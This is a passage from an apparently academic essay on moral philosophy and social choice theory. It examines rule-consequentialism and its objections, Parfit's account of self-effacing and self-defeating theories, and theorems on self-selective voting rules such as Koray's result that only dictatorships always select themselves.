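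Ranking outcomes by rights violations also brings back something close to a strict circle, because counting violations requires a list of rights. If each code supplies its own list, the Liberty world may contain few violations by Liberty's list, and the Equality world few by Equality's. Heavy taxation, for example, violates rights on one list and protects rights on the other. Comparing the worlds would require a single list, and choosing it would settle much of the dispute between the codes.

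If the ranking instead contains only well-being, the theory can explain a good deal. The entry suggests that justice might consist in following whichever practices promote overall welfare and equality, so that people's rights result from the selection rather than being assumed in it. But this won't satisfy someone who thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if their suffering does no good. The entry's account of punishment refers to deterring crime, keeping dangerous people off the streets, reinforcing the rules and perhaps satisfying victims' desire for revenge. A believer in desert would say that none of these is the point of punishment. Supporters of Liberty could make the same complaint about coercion. The theory would have judged their code by a standard they reject, as we would expect from the five-premise argument.

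Hooker's ranking falls between these extremes. He leaves out rights and desert, which his theory can then try to explain, but he includes priority for the worst off, which the theory presupposes. Even a ranking based only on well-being requires some moral decisions. For example, rule-consequentialists disagree about whether the pleasure sadists take in others' pain should count in a code's favour.

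Such theories can still be useful despite the dilemma. A theory that presupposes the value of well-being, for example, can explain why we should keep promises. But it explains less as more disputed values are included in the ranking, and it loses more supporters of rival codes as more of those values are left out.

### The incoherence objection

Another objection concerns what happens after people have chosen a code. J. J. C. Smart, an Australian philosopher who thought we should judge each act by its own consequences, imagined a man on a desert island who promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After being rescued, the man realises that a hospital could do more good with the money. A rule-consequentialist may have to say that he should still keep his promise. Smart asked why anyone who supports rules because she cares about human happiness would follow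 a rule when breaking it would make people happier.

Smart objects that following a rule sometimes does less good than breaking it. Rule-consequentialists could add an exception for every such case, but their theory would then require the same acts as Smart's theory, and the rules would be pointless. They can reject these exceptions because an endlessly qualified code would be very hard to teach and internalise, and nobody could rely on people who were always looking for exceptions. But if they keep the rules simple, Smart's objection still applies. Critics call it incoherent to aim for the best outcome and then forbid the act that produces it.

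Hooker replies that neither part of his theory commits anyone to maximising the good with every act. The first part is that we select rules by the expected value of people internalising them, and the second is that we judge acts by those rules. He gives the example of Sue, who wants above all to act in ways that she can defend impartially. She believes that following impartially justified rules is defensible in this way, and that rule-consequentialism gives the best account of which rules those are. She can therefore keep a promise without contradicting herself, even when breaking it would do slightly more good.

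This reply works only if there is a reason to accept the theory other than a desire for the best outcome. Hooker admits that an argument from that desire assumes a premise that many people question. According to the encyclopedia entry, other starting points are also attractive, such as acting on a code that nobody could reasonably reject. Hooker therefore argues from our considered convictions, the moral judgements we remain confident about after reflection. He thinks rule-consequentialism does better than its rivals at matching these convictions, tying them together and giving them an impartial justification.

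Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, accepts that this defeats the usual form of the objection but thinks a version about moral reasons survives. If more well-being is always better, and its goodness gives us moral reasons, we seem to have more reason to do the act that produces the most well-being than the act the code requires. Replacing well-being with equality wouldn't help, because we would have the same kind of reason to produce more equality.

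Sue's concern for impartiality doesn't settle the matter either. Rajczi notes that John Rawls's principles of justice, which people would choose without knowing their own place in society, are also impartial, and so are the principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A defender of Hooker might have to say that we simply have decisive moral reason to follow the ideal code. This is coherent, but Rajczi thinks she then can't explain why the right rules are those that maximise well-being rather than some other good. He concludes that the objection weakens rule-consequentialism but doesn't refute it. This seems right, and the question she can't answer is where $R$ comes from.

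### Whether convictions are the real standard

Hooker's defence answers one objection but exposes his theory to another. If we accept the ranking because it selects a code that matches our convictions, those convictions seem to determine which code is selected. Hooker comes close to saying this. He thinks we are so sure of some judgements, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, that if a theory contradicted them, we would never "take that theory's side in a fight with such convictions".

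Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, argues that the theory is either inconsistent or relies on an ultimate value that isn't consequentialist. Part of his evidence is that Hooker lets considered convictions break ties between codes with equal expected value. The ranking doesn't favor either code, so the preference for one must come from somewhere else, which suggests to Card that matching our convictions has some moral value of its own.

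The stated reason for breaking ties in favour of the more familiar code is that change tends to have bad effects that nobody expects. But if we know that these effects are usually bad, we should already have allowed for them in the expected value of the less familiar code, and the tie-breaker would count the same risk twice. Rule-consequentialists could answer that their estimates are rough and that the tie-breaker is a sensible precaution against error. That would keep the tie-breaker consequentialist, but it would justify favouring familiar practices, including bad ones, rather than the convictions that survive reflection.

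The tie-breaker is only a small part of the theory, but Suikkanen makes a more general version of the complaint in *A Dilemma for Rule-Consequentialism* by asking which code applies when circumstances change. In one case, a demon makes people slightly worse off whenever someone keeps a promise to them. If the code that is ideal for our present world still applies, breaking promises remains wrong, although it now seems harmless or even kind. In another, an angel more than compensates the victims of sadists, so sadism increases overall well-being. If the code that is ideal for the new circumstances applies, sadism is permissible, although it still seems wrong.

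A rule-consequentialist could try to avoid these results by adjusting the rules' weights, so that a rule against injuring people overrides the duty to keep promises in the first case and the permission for sadism in the second. But Suikkanen argues that the weights must also be set by their effects on well-being. If we set them by our convictions instead, the theory becomes a "spare wheel" that adds nothing. He thinks we would do better to accept several basic duties that don't derive from a single principle, as W. D. Ross did, since these can match our convictions in both cases.

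Cases involving demons and angels are a weak basis for rejecting a theory, and some people will distrust their own reactions to such strange cases. Hooker can also say that a list of duties gives no unified justification for them, and that his theory helps when our convictions are uncertain or conflict. On this view, the ranking isn't redundant, because we test it on cases we are sure about and then use it on the others.

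But the clear cases don't determine the ranking. A plain sum of well-being and a weighted sum would both support rules against assault, theft and lying, but they rank different codes highest for the society with two groups. Hooker can't appeal to a firm and widely shared conviction to choose between them, since he considers that question unresolved.

Nilekani compares moral intuitions to experimental results, which scientists use to test theories but can also reinterpret or reject. He faces a similar problem because he wants a second-order theory to help us criticise our intuitions, yet he judges a moral system's plausibility partly by how closely it resembles common-sense morality. We can use the theory to correct an intuition only if we have some other reason to trust its ranking, which he has not yet specified.

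Hooker's method lets us revise theory and convictions in light of each other. This may make them a better standard than an untested ranking, but it does not make them neutral between the codes. In the three-code example, an egalitarian who tests the rows against her convictions could keep Welfare's row because it selects Equality, and a libertarian could reject it for the same reason.

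## Codes judged by their own standards

People who cannot agree on a ranking might try to do without a shared one. They could ask, for each code, whether the outcome of adopting it is the best available by that code's own standard. A code that passes this test is self-endorsing. If $R_c$ is the ranking that belongs to code $c$, then $c$ passes when

$$R_c(f(c)) \geq R_c(f(d)) \quad \text{for every } d \in C$$

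Each code's supporters check it using their own row of scores, so nobody has to accept anyone else's scores. Because the test compares scores only within a row, the rows don't need a common unit.

In the three-code example, Liberty passes because it scores its own world at 30 and no other world above 16. Equality also passes, scoring its own world at 10 and no other above 7. Welfare fails because it scores the Equality world at 6 and its own at 5. The test therefore removes Welfare and leaves the two codes whose supporters disagree most, with each code scoring the other's world at 0.

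Whether a code passes also depends on which rivals are on the list. If nobody had thought of Equality, Welfare would have passed, since in Welfare's row the Welfare world scores 5 and the Liberty world scores 4. Liberty would fail if someone thought of a code that led to even less coercion, perhaps by allowing a larger police force.

### When no code passes, and when any code can

Sometimes every code fails. Imagine three codes called Truth, Thrift and Peace, which rank worlds by how few lies, how little waste and how few quarrels they contain. People lie least in the Thrift world, where they are too busy to have much to hide. They waste least in the Peace world, because feuds and lawsuits are expensive, and they quarrel least in the Truth world, because they trust one another. Each code then ranks another code's world first, and none of them endorses itself. (A committee that votes on its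 own voting rule can run into the same trouble.)

A society that tried to follow these rankings might never settle on one code. If people adopted Truth, they would see that Thrift leads to fewer lies and switch to it. If they took on Thrift's ranking along with its rules, they would then switch to Peace, and from Peace back to Truth. They could stop at Thrift by continuing to rank worlds by the number of lies. But then Truth's ranking would be their master code, and they would have no more reason to start with that ranking than with either of the others.

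A code can also pass its own test too easily. For example, a code might require people to wear red hats on Tuesdays and define the best world as the one where the most people live by the code. It passes as long as adopting it gets more people to live by it than adopting any other code would. This is true whatever else the code requires or allows, so a code that permitted slavery could pass in the same way.

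We could refuse to count such rankings. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives a reason to refuse. Parfit could fulfil more duties by constantly promising to do what he was going to do anyway, but nobody thinks this would make the outcome better. This seems right, but it is a moral judgement about rankings, and the test was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. It is also hard to know how far to take this judgement. Parfit imagines a world in which poverty, illness and natural disasters have ended, so that hardly anyone needs help. Some people would think this world worse in one respect, because it would contain fewer admirable acts.

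Many serious codes have a milder form of the same advantage. Liberty forbids coercion and ranks worlds by how little of it they contain. People can often refrain from coercing each other just by deciding to, but Welfare's supporters can't make lives go well that way. The test therefore tends to favour codes whose aims consist mostly of obeying their own rules.

### How a theory can do badly by its own standard

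Welfare's failure is an example of what Parfit calls indirect self-defeat. A theory is indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well than they otherwise would.

One of his examples is Kate, a writer who believes that she has most reason to do whatever will make her own life happiest. Her strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible, so she sometimes works until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less. But she would do that only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her, so she is better off with a desire that sometimes makes her act against her own happiness.

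A theory can be indirectly self-defeating for a group, too. Parfit calls people pure do-gooders if they are always disposed to try to bring about the best outcome. Much of our happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on these. They might also persuade themselves too easily that the death of someone they disliked would be for the best. A world of pure do-gooders could therefore be worse, by their own standard, than a world of people with other motives.

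In these cases the harm comes from people's motives or from their mistakes. A theory is directly collectively self-defeating if everyone follows it successfully and everyone still achieves their aims less well than if nobody had followed it. *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell 2021) describes a case in which two parents cannot communicate, and each must either give their own child a benefit or give the other's child a somewhat larger one. Suppose the benefits are 3 and 4. Common-sense morality requires parents to put their own children first, so each child gets 3. If both parents had helped the other's child, each child would have got 4. Yet whatever the other parent does, each parent adds 3 to their own child's total by putting that child first, and nothing by helping the other's.

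A theory is self-effacing if it implies that people should try to believe some other theory. For example, a consequentialist might think that theft is bad only when it makes the outcome worse. But the outcome might be better if people thought that stealing was wrong in itself and felt remorse when they stole. Her theory would then imply that people should try to believe a morality that condemns theft in itself. Any code that fails the self-endorsement test is self-effacing in roughly this way, because by its own ranking it would be better for people to adopt a rival.

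### Why a self-effacing theory might still be correct

Parfit argues that a self-effacing theory does not fail by its own standards. If a world of pure do-gooders would be worse than some other possible world, consequentialism implies that we should not become pure do-gooders, or remain so if we can change. People who could change but don't are not doing what the theory requires, so the bad results do not count against it. Similarly, if a doctor tells a patient to move to a healthier climate, and the patient refuses and dies, the advice is not to blame. And since, as Parfit puts it, "It is not the aim of a theory to be believed," consequentialism would achieve its aim if everyone managed to believe another theory and the outcome improved.

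This reply assumes that people can change their motives or beliefs. For cases where they can't, Parfit imagines that Satan knows which moral theory is best and makes belief in it have bad effects by that theory's own standard. If the best theory forbids deceit and coercion, Satan makes those who believe it more deceitful and coercive, in spite of their intentions. It might be better if nobody believed the theory, but Satan's interference doesn't show that the theory is mistaken.

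Chappell argues more generally that any sane moral theory could be self-effacing, including the correct one. Any such theory requires people to prevent disasters, and a demon could threaten a disaster unless people gave the theory up. Whether such a demon exists doesn't affect which moral theory is true, so a theory that is self-effacing in the actual world is no more likely to be false than one that merely could have been.

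According to Chappell, Parfit later seemed to forget this. In the final volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit suggests that if act consequentialism is self-effacing, this could be indirect evidence for a rival moral theory. Chappell finds this deeply puzzling because it contradicts the earlier book and Parfit never explains it.

The earlier book allows one exception. Some philosophers see morality as a social product, and John Rawls held that an acceptable moral theory must meet a "publicity condition", meaning that everyone ought to accept it and acknowledge it to one another. On such views, a moral theory can't be self-effacing. Parfit leaves open whether these views are right. If they are, the publicity condition is what justifies the self-endorsement test, so anyone using the test must first defend that condition.

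Welfare has failed and two of the three rows now favour Equality, but Parfit has an argument against counting this kind of support as evidence. Suppose it is in our interests to believe that keeping promises is rational even when we lose more than we gain by it. If it is rational to do only what serves our interests, this belief is false. If rationality doesn't require that, the belief's usefulness to us still does not show that it is true.

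Parfit illustrates this with two people on an island. One has a bomb and forces the other to work as his slave by threatening to blow them both up. The slave could win his freedom by making himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, because the bomber would see that threatening him was useless. But if the bomber forgot this and threatened him over a coconut, the former slave would refuse to hand it over, and both would die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the belief but irrational to act on it.

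The same reasoning applies to Welfare and Equality. If Welfare's ranking is correct, then narrow gaps are not what makes the Equality world good. If it is incorrect, the 6 it gives the Equality world is not evidence of anything. Welfare's supporters have a good reason to live by Equality, but not to believe that it is right about what matters.

### Whether act consequentialism is self-effacing

Philosophers disagree about whether act consequentialism, the theory that people ought to do whatever produces the best outcome, is self-effacing. Critics argue that people who accepted it couldn't be good friends or commit themselves to projects, and that nobody could rely on their promises. Defenders can reply that, if so, the theory itself implies that people shouldn't accept it, so these losses are no objection to it. But then the theory seems to have stopped guiding anyone and would, in Bernard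 Williams's phrase, "usher itself from the scene".

Parfit thought that consequentialism was at most partly self-effacing. If everyone came to believe some version of common-sense morality and forgot why, they would have no reason to revise it when circumstances changed, even if it began to make a nuclear war more likely. He suggested that a few people should go on believing consequentialism and keep evidence of how everyone else acquired their beliefs. Williams had objected that letting only an elite know the true theory treats the majority like the natives in a colony. Parfit answered that these few people needed no special status and would act only if things went badly.

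In *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?*, Venkatesh argues that the usual case for self-effacement depends on a bad inference. It might be worse if everyone accepted act-consequentialism, but this doesn't show that any particular person ought to reject it. He borrows an example in which adults are standing around a frozen pond when a child falls through the ice in the middle. The ice will hold one rescuer but not two. If you know nobody else will go, you should go, even though it would be disastrous if everyone did.

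Accepting act consequentialism may be safe for a few people but harmful if many do it. One politician who broke promises whenever that did more good would hardly weaken the general practice of promising, and her policies might lift many people out of poverty. Parfit wrote in 1983 that most people would clearly go on having much the same motives, so it might be better if a few became pure do-gooders. How much weight to put on such cases is a factual question. A politician's broken promises tend to become public, so the damage may be greater than Venkatesh supposes.

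Venkatesh accepts that act consequentialism is probably self-effacing for groups. In another borrowed example, Fred and Mary have a neglected garden. The best result would be for one to water while the other weeds. If both watered, they would drown the plants. Each knows that the other will probably do nothing, and since watering is more urgent, each ought to water and leave the weeds. Yet it isn't true that together they ought to do this. Similarly, each person might do well to accept act consequentialism while society does well not to teach or enforce it. Venkatesh admits this is odd, because groups would then have to discourage their members from accepting a morality that is both true and right for each of them to believe.

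The scores in the three-code example assume that everyone adopts the chosen code. Welfare fails on that assumption, but one Welfare supporter in a society of egalitarians might do more good than one more egalitarian would. Welfare, with the same ranking, could therefore fail the test as a code for society but pass it as a code for that one supporter.

### Fullhart's defence of self-defeating theories

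Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues that we have no reason to reject a theory simply because it is directly self-defeating. He begins with a utopian community discussing how to live. One member proposes that each person individually do the best he can for everyone's freedom and flourishing. Another shows that they would all do far better under a different plan. The first replies that he never denied this and only said what each of them ought to do. The others are unimpressed, as many philosophers would be.

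Fullhart's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold Andy and Betty in separate cells. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if each informs on the other, both get seven. If only one informs, that person goes free and the other gets ten. Whatever Betty does, Andy spends less time in prison by informing, and the same is true for her. So if they both act in their own interests, they each serve seven years instead of one.

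Critics say that a theory of self-interest contradicts itself here, because it implies that each prisoner ought to inform and that the pair ought not to. Fullhart replies that the two verdicts are consistent because they rest on different comparisons. To decide what Andy should do, we take Betty's choice as given and compare his two options. Fullhart calls this the Act Perspective. To decide what they should do together, we compare combinations of their choices, which he calls the Pattern Perspective.

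Andy can still follow only one of them, and Fullhart thinks it should be the Act Perspective, because it takes account of everything Andy knows, including what other people are likely to do. Fullhart gives the example of a dictatorship that controls 100,000 people with electronic bracelets, which suddenly stop working. If everyone took theirs off at once, they could overthrow the government, but if anyone failed to, the government would torture and execute those who had taken theirs off. They have no time to talk. The best pattern is for everyone to revolt, but each person can be nearly certain that somebody will lose their nerve, so each ought to keep the bracelet on.

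This argument does not directly defend codes that fail the self-endorsement test. Fullhart leaves out indirect self-defeat, which includes cases where simply accepting a theory has bad effects, because he isn't sure that every kind deserves the same answer. For those cases we have to rely on Parfit and Chappell. Fullhart also grants that particular subjects, such as morality, may have requirements of their own. Parfit held that morality is essentially a collective code, an answer to how we should all act, and that a moral theory fails if it is directly self-defeating for the group.

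Chappell is not sure that morality has to succeed collectively. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a human faces an alien that cares only about paperclips. If both cooperate, they save two billion lives and two paperclips, and if both defect, they save one billion lives and one paperclip. But whatever the alien does, the human saves a billion fewer lives and two more paperclips by cooperating than by defecting. Chappell thinks the benevolent choice is to defect.

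People choosing a code for a whole society, though, are choosing between patterns, as the utopian community is. For them, a limited version of the test seems sound. If a code's world ranks below a rival's in every party's row, the parties would be foolish to adopt that code, and they don't need a master code to see it. The two parents are in this position, since each prefers 4 for their own child to 3.

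In the three-code example, however, Liberty's supporters score the Welfare world at 16 and the Equality world at 0, so Welfare is their second choice. Removing Welfare because the Equality world scores higher by Welfare's own standard means judging the two worlds by that standard instead of Liberty's. The test is therefore mainly useful to people who already accept a standard and want to find out whether they should adopt the code that goes with it. It gives Liberty's supporters no reason to drop Welfare from the list.

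### Practical equilibrium

Many philosophers test moral theories by reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. They usually take "fit" to mean that the theory entails the judgements, or is at least consistent with them. In *Practical Equilibrium*, Eggleston (2010) proposes that a theory can also fit a person's moral intuitions by implying that it is morally good for her to have them. On this view, a self-effacing theory may be in harmony with our beliefs, though others see it as awkwardly at odds with them.

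Eggleston considers the punishment of innocent people. Act utilitarianism holds that an act is right if no alternative would produce more well-being, which implies that punishing an innocent person could sometimes be right. Nearly everyone has the intuition that it never is. Under reflective equilibrium, this conflict counts against utilitarianism. Eggleston thinks we should also ask whether it is good, by utilitarian standards, that people have this intuition.

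Utilitarians judge beliefs, like acts, by their effects on well-being. If people thought that punishing the innocent was sometimes justified, they would live in fear that they or their families would be punished, either in the rare cases where this did the most good or because officials wrongly thought it did. A society that rules out such punishment completely gives up the benefit in those rare cases but avoids all that fear. By utilitarian standards, it is therefore good for people to believe that punishing the innocent is always wrong, even though utilitarianism implies that this belief is false.

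Eggleston concedes that Kant's theory is an exception. It forbids people to use their own reason merely as a means, which they would do by cultivating a useful false belief. If a Kantian would also refuse to give up her theory to appease Chappell's demon, then either her theory is a counterexample to his argument or it does not count as sane by his standard.

Some non-consequentialist theories, however, can approve of false intuitions. Eggleston imagines a theorist, Sam, who accepts Frances Kamm's complicated principles, one of which takes more than 300 words to state. Sam adds a duty to cultivate whatever intuitions will minimize one's own wrongdoing. Since most people would struggle to follow Kamm's principles, Sam's theory approves of simpler intuitions that conflict with them. To apply his theory, Sam has to compare how serious different wrongs are, so its approval still depends on a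 ranking.

Eggleston argues that approval should count because when we have a moral intuition, we implicitly claim both that it is true and that it is good for us to have it. The utilitarian William Godwin thought that if he could save only one person, he ought to save an archbishop instead of his father. But he added that if he saved his father, everyone would see that he had his heart in the right place. His theory implies that the intuition to save his father is false but good for us to have.

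This agreement may not extend to the reasons behind it. A woman who is horrified by the punishment of innocent people probably thinks her horror is good because they don't deserve to suffer. A utilitarian thinks it is good because punishing innocent people would frighten others. If a government could punish innocent people in complete secrecy, the utilitarian's reason would be much weaker, but hers would not.

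Approval also comes from the theory's own ranking, so it can't show that the ranking is right. If the forecasts for whole societies also hold for one person's intuitions, Welfare approves of an egalitarian's intuitions, because its row puts the Equality world first, and disapproves of a libertarian's, because it puts the Liberty world last. The egalitarian and the libertarian can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to accept Welfare's row.

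Eggleston has another argument for counting approval, based on a standard from outside the theory. He says we care about a theory's implications partly because we want "a theory we can live with". We imagine a society that widely accepts the theory and ask whether we would find life there "to our liking". To answer, we have to predict how its members would behave, and they would act on the intuitions the theory approves of as well as those it entails. A society of utilitarians who were horrified by the punishment of the innocent would be safer than their theory alone suggests.

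That is a good point about forecasting, but it turns the test back into the selection scheme. The prediction of what life in the society would be like is $f$, and our liking or disliking that life is $R$. Someone who hopes to start a business may like the sound of the Liberty world, while someone who depends on publicly funded care may dread it. Liking is also a doubtful moral standard, since a slaveholder might like life in his own society very much. To discount his liking, we would need a standard that doesn't come from it.

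Eggleston thinks harmony with a person's intuitions, whether by entailment or by approval, is necessary but not sufficient to justify a theory to her. She must also find the theory compelling on other grounds. The woman in his example accepts utilitarianism mainly because she is committed to impartiality, maximisation, and certain conceptions of individualism and well-being. Those commitments settle most of her ranking before she asks whether the theory approves of her intuitions.

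## Voting rules that have to choose themselves

Anyone who combines several codes' rankings needs a rule for combining them, and the five-premise argument raises the question of what justifies that rule. One possible answer is that the rule would choose itself. Social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, has an exact version of this idea for voting rules. A voting rule works from the voters' rankings of outcomes, whereas a self-endorsing code has its own. People can therefore use a voting rule to choose among several rules, including itself, and see whether it wins.

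In 1962, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock pointed out that people who choose a decision-making rule together need a second rule for making that choice, and asked how people would choose the second rule. According to Barberà and Jackson's *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the two economists then avoided the question and wrote about full consent instead.

### A rule that votes itself out

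Nine voters have to choose one of three options, and they rank them like this:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 3 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | b | a |

The plurality rule elects the option with the most first places, so it elects a, which has 4. The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each third. Option a gets 8 points, b gets 4 + 6 + 2 = 12, and c gets 3 + 4 = 7, so the Borda count elects b.

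Now the same voters have to choose between the two rules. If they care only about which option wins, each prefers the rule that leads to the option she likes better. Four voters prefer a to b, so they vote for plurality, while the other five prefer b and vote for Borda. Under plurality, Borda wins 5 to 4, so plurality does not select itself. The Borda count does select itself, since with only two candidates it gives the same result as a majority vote.

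This depends on which other rules are on the ballot. Suppose someone adds a perverse rule that elects the option with the fewest first places, which is c. The voters' preferences over a, b and c haven't changed, and each voter now ranks the three rules in the same order as the options they elect. Plurality gets 4 first places, Borda gets 3 and the perverse rule gets 2, so plurality picks itself.

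In other situations, the Borda count selects another rule over itself. In an example from Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (2008), two voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, b beats a by 9 points to 8. If the first voter were a dictator, a would win. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so a Borda vote between the two rules selects the dictatorship.

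### Koray's theorem

The economist Semih Koray asked which rules never reject themselves. His answer, in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems* (2000), covers rules that take any set of voters' rankings, for any number of options, and return a single winner. It uses four terms:

- A rule is neutral if the options' names make no difference. If every voter swaps a and b in her ranking, the rule swaps them in the result.
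- A rule is unanimous if it elects any option that everyone ranks first.
- A rule is dictatorial if there is one voter whose first choice always wins.
- A rule is universally self-selective if it picks itself whatever the voters' rankings are, and whatever finite set of neutral rules it has to compete with.

Koray proved that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial.

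Two rules often elect the same option, which leaves voters with no preference between them. A rule passes the test if it wins under at least one way of breaking these ties. Koray and Slinko explain that requiring it to win under every way of breaking them would make the test useless. When all the rules elect the same option, breaking the ties could produce any rankings at all, so only a rule that ignored the voters would be sure to pick itself.

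Dictatorships pass because the dictator ranks rules by their outcomes. Her own dictatorship leads to her favourite option, so no other rule can rank above it.

To prove the other half of the theorem, suppose that a neutral and unanimous rule F never rejects itself, and that it elects a from the options a, b and c. Take another neutral rule, G, that elects b in the same situation. Voters who prefer a to b will prefer F to G, and the rest will prefer G to F, so the contest between F and G is the contest between a and b under different names. F has to pick itself over G, and because F is neutral, it must also elect a when a and b are the only options. Removing c therefore can't change the winner.

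The same reasoning shows that removing losing options never changes F's winner. Social choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Plurality lacks it. If we remove c from the nine-voter example, the two voters who ranked c first move to b, and b beats a by 5 to 4.

Independence has two further consequences. One is that F never elects an option if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. If everyone preferred b to a and F elected a, independence would require F to keep electing a after every option except a and b was removed. But b would then be everyone's first choice, and a unanimous rule would have to elect it.

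The other is that F's pairwise choices form a ranking without cycles. Suppose F picks a over b, and b over c. When all three are available, F can't elect c, because c would have to beat b after a was removed. It can't elect b either, because b would have to beat a after c was removed. So F elects a, and a must also beat c when b is removed.

F therefore turns the voters' rankings into a consistent group ranking, so the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. In the standard form that *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) sets out, when there are at least three options, no method of forming a group ranking can have all five of these features: it accepts every possible set of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, satisfies independence, avoids cycles and has no dictator. F has the first four, so it must have a dictator.

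Koray and Slinko's proof locates the dictator by repeatedly dividing a group of voters. Call a group decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree about two options and everyone else disagrees with them. Take a decisive group that leaves somebody out, and divide it into two parts. Suppose one part ranks the options a, b, c, the other part ranks them b, c, a, and everyone outside the group ranks them c, a, b. The whole group prefers b to c, so b beats c. If b also beats a, the second part is decisive, because only its members prefer b to a. If a beats b, then a also beats c, and the first part is decisive, because only its members prefer a to c. Either way a smaller group is decisive, so we can keep dividing until the group has one member, and a few more steps show that she is a dictator.

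If unanimity is not required, one other kind of rule, the anti-dictatorship, also always picks itself. It elects whatever a particular voter likes least. She ranks the anti-dictatorship last because it leads to her least favourite option, and so it elects itself. The fact that a rule always picks itself is therefore no evidence that it is a good rule.

### Testing rules two at a time

Koray's test may seem too strict, because a rule has to beat any number of rivals at once. Real societies usually compare their rule with one alternative. In 1918, Swiss voters replaced a majority system with proportional representation, and in 2011 British voters kept first-past-the-post (the plurality rule) instead of adopting the instant run-off. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera and Kerman, 2025) therefore requires only that a rule choose itself over each rival separately.

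They prove that a neutral rule passes the two-rule test if and only if it passes Koray's, so among neutral and unanimous rules only dictatorships pass. The two tests are equivalent because the argument for independence needs only one rival rule.

Hermida-Rivera and Kerman get a more encouraging result by restricting the voters' rankings. An option is a strong Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, if more than half of the voters prefer it in every one-on-one comparison with another option. In the nine-voter example, b is a strong Condorcet winner because it beats a by 5 to 4 and c by 7 to 2. They consider only situations with such a winner, and only rules that are anonymous, meaning that it doesn't matter which voter holds which ranking. Among neutral, unanimous and anonymous rules, only Condorcet's rule, which elects the strong Condorcet winner, passes in all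 of these situations.

Condorcet's rule passes because any rival must elect either the same option, which produces a tie, or one that most voters like less. Every other rule fails because in some situation it elects a different option from Condorcet's rule, and most voters then prefer Condorcet's rule. Any rule of this kind has to follow the majority when there are only two candidates, so it must choose Condorcet's rule over itself. Plurality failed this way in the nine-voter example.

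This escape depends on voters' preferences producing a Condorcet winner, which no constitution can guarantee. If three voters rank the options a, b, c, then b, c, a, and then c, a, b, each option loses to another by 2 to 1, so there is no Condorcet winner. Such cycles can't arise if the options lie on a line, like tax rates, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. An earlier thesis, Ünel's *Explorations of self-selective social choice functions* (1999), showed that some rules without a dictator are self-selective when preferences are single-peaked.

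### Choosing which rivals count

Koray and Slinko restrict the rules instead of the voters. They think Koray's original test was too strong to be useful, partly because a rule had to pick itself even against rules that no society would consider. In their main example, the constitution bans any rule that could elect an option when everyone prefers some other one. They call an option Pareto optimal if there is no other option that everyone prefers to it.

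With at least three voters, dictatorships and Pareto anti-dictatorships are the only permitted rules that always pick themselves over the other permitted rules. A Pareto anti-dictatorship elects whichever Pareto optimal option a particular voter likes least. Koray and Slinko defend it as a complex arrangement that is always efficient, depends on everyone's opinion and gives nobody an unfair advantage.

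This offers little escape, though. In the nine-voter example, all three options are Pareto optimal because each is somebody's first choice. If the anti-dictator is one of the four voters who rank the options a, b, c, the rule elects c, even though seven of the nine voters prefer b to c. Restricting the rivals to rules that elect somebody's first choice does not help much either, since Ünel found that dictatorship was still the only self-selective rule in a similar case.

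Koray and Şenocak (2024), in *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences*, apply the test to families of rules. A family is selection-closed if each member, when it chooses among rules, picks some member of the family, though not necessarily itself. Şenocak (2009), in *Universally Selection-Closed Families of Social Choice Functions*, gives an example with four voters in which a version of Condorcet's rule and the Borda count pick each other, so the choice stays within the pair. When the same voters choose between a dictatorship and the Condorcet rule, however, the Condorcet rule picks the dictatorship.

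This pattern is general. Apart from the family of all neutral rules, a family is always selection-closed only if its members are all dictatorships or anti-dictatorships.

A weaker version of the test lets each rule bring other members of its family onto the ballot, as long as they all pick themselves once they are there. This can help a rule pass, as in the nine-voter example, where plurality picked itself once the perverse rule was added. Many families of rules that award points by place pass the weaker test, if a higher place always earns more points than a lower one. The families based on Condorcet winners and on Pareto optimality fail it.

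The two-rule test favours Condorcet's rule when there is a strong Condorcet winner, and the weaker family test favours rules that award points. Both are reasonable ways to relax Koray's condition, so anyone using self-selection to choose a voting rule must first choose between the tests.

### Rules for changing the rules

Barberà and Jackson ask which voting rules a society would keep if it could vote to change them. In their model, every vote is between the status quo and a change, which passes if at least *s* people vote for it. The voting rule is the quota *s*, which people choose before they know what the proposals will be. Each voter knows only how likely she is to favour change, and wants to be on the winning side as often as possible.

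A quota of *s* votes is self-stable if, for every alternative quota, fewer than *s* voters prefer the alternative. This test is easier to pass than Koray's because the existing rule stays in place unless enough people vote against it.

If every voter has the same chance of favouring change and the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable quota. This is true even in a conservative society where each person has only a 1% chance of favouring change. However a vote splits, each person is more likely to be in the larger group than in the smaller one, so she wants the larger group to win.

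When people differ, there may be no self-stable quota. Barberà and Jackson describe five voters whose chances of favouring change are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 3/16. Their preferred quotas are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If the quota is 3, the first three voters have enough votes to lower it to 2. The last two then have enough votes to raise it back to 3. Quotas of 1, 4 and 5 are not self-stable either.

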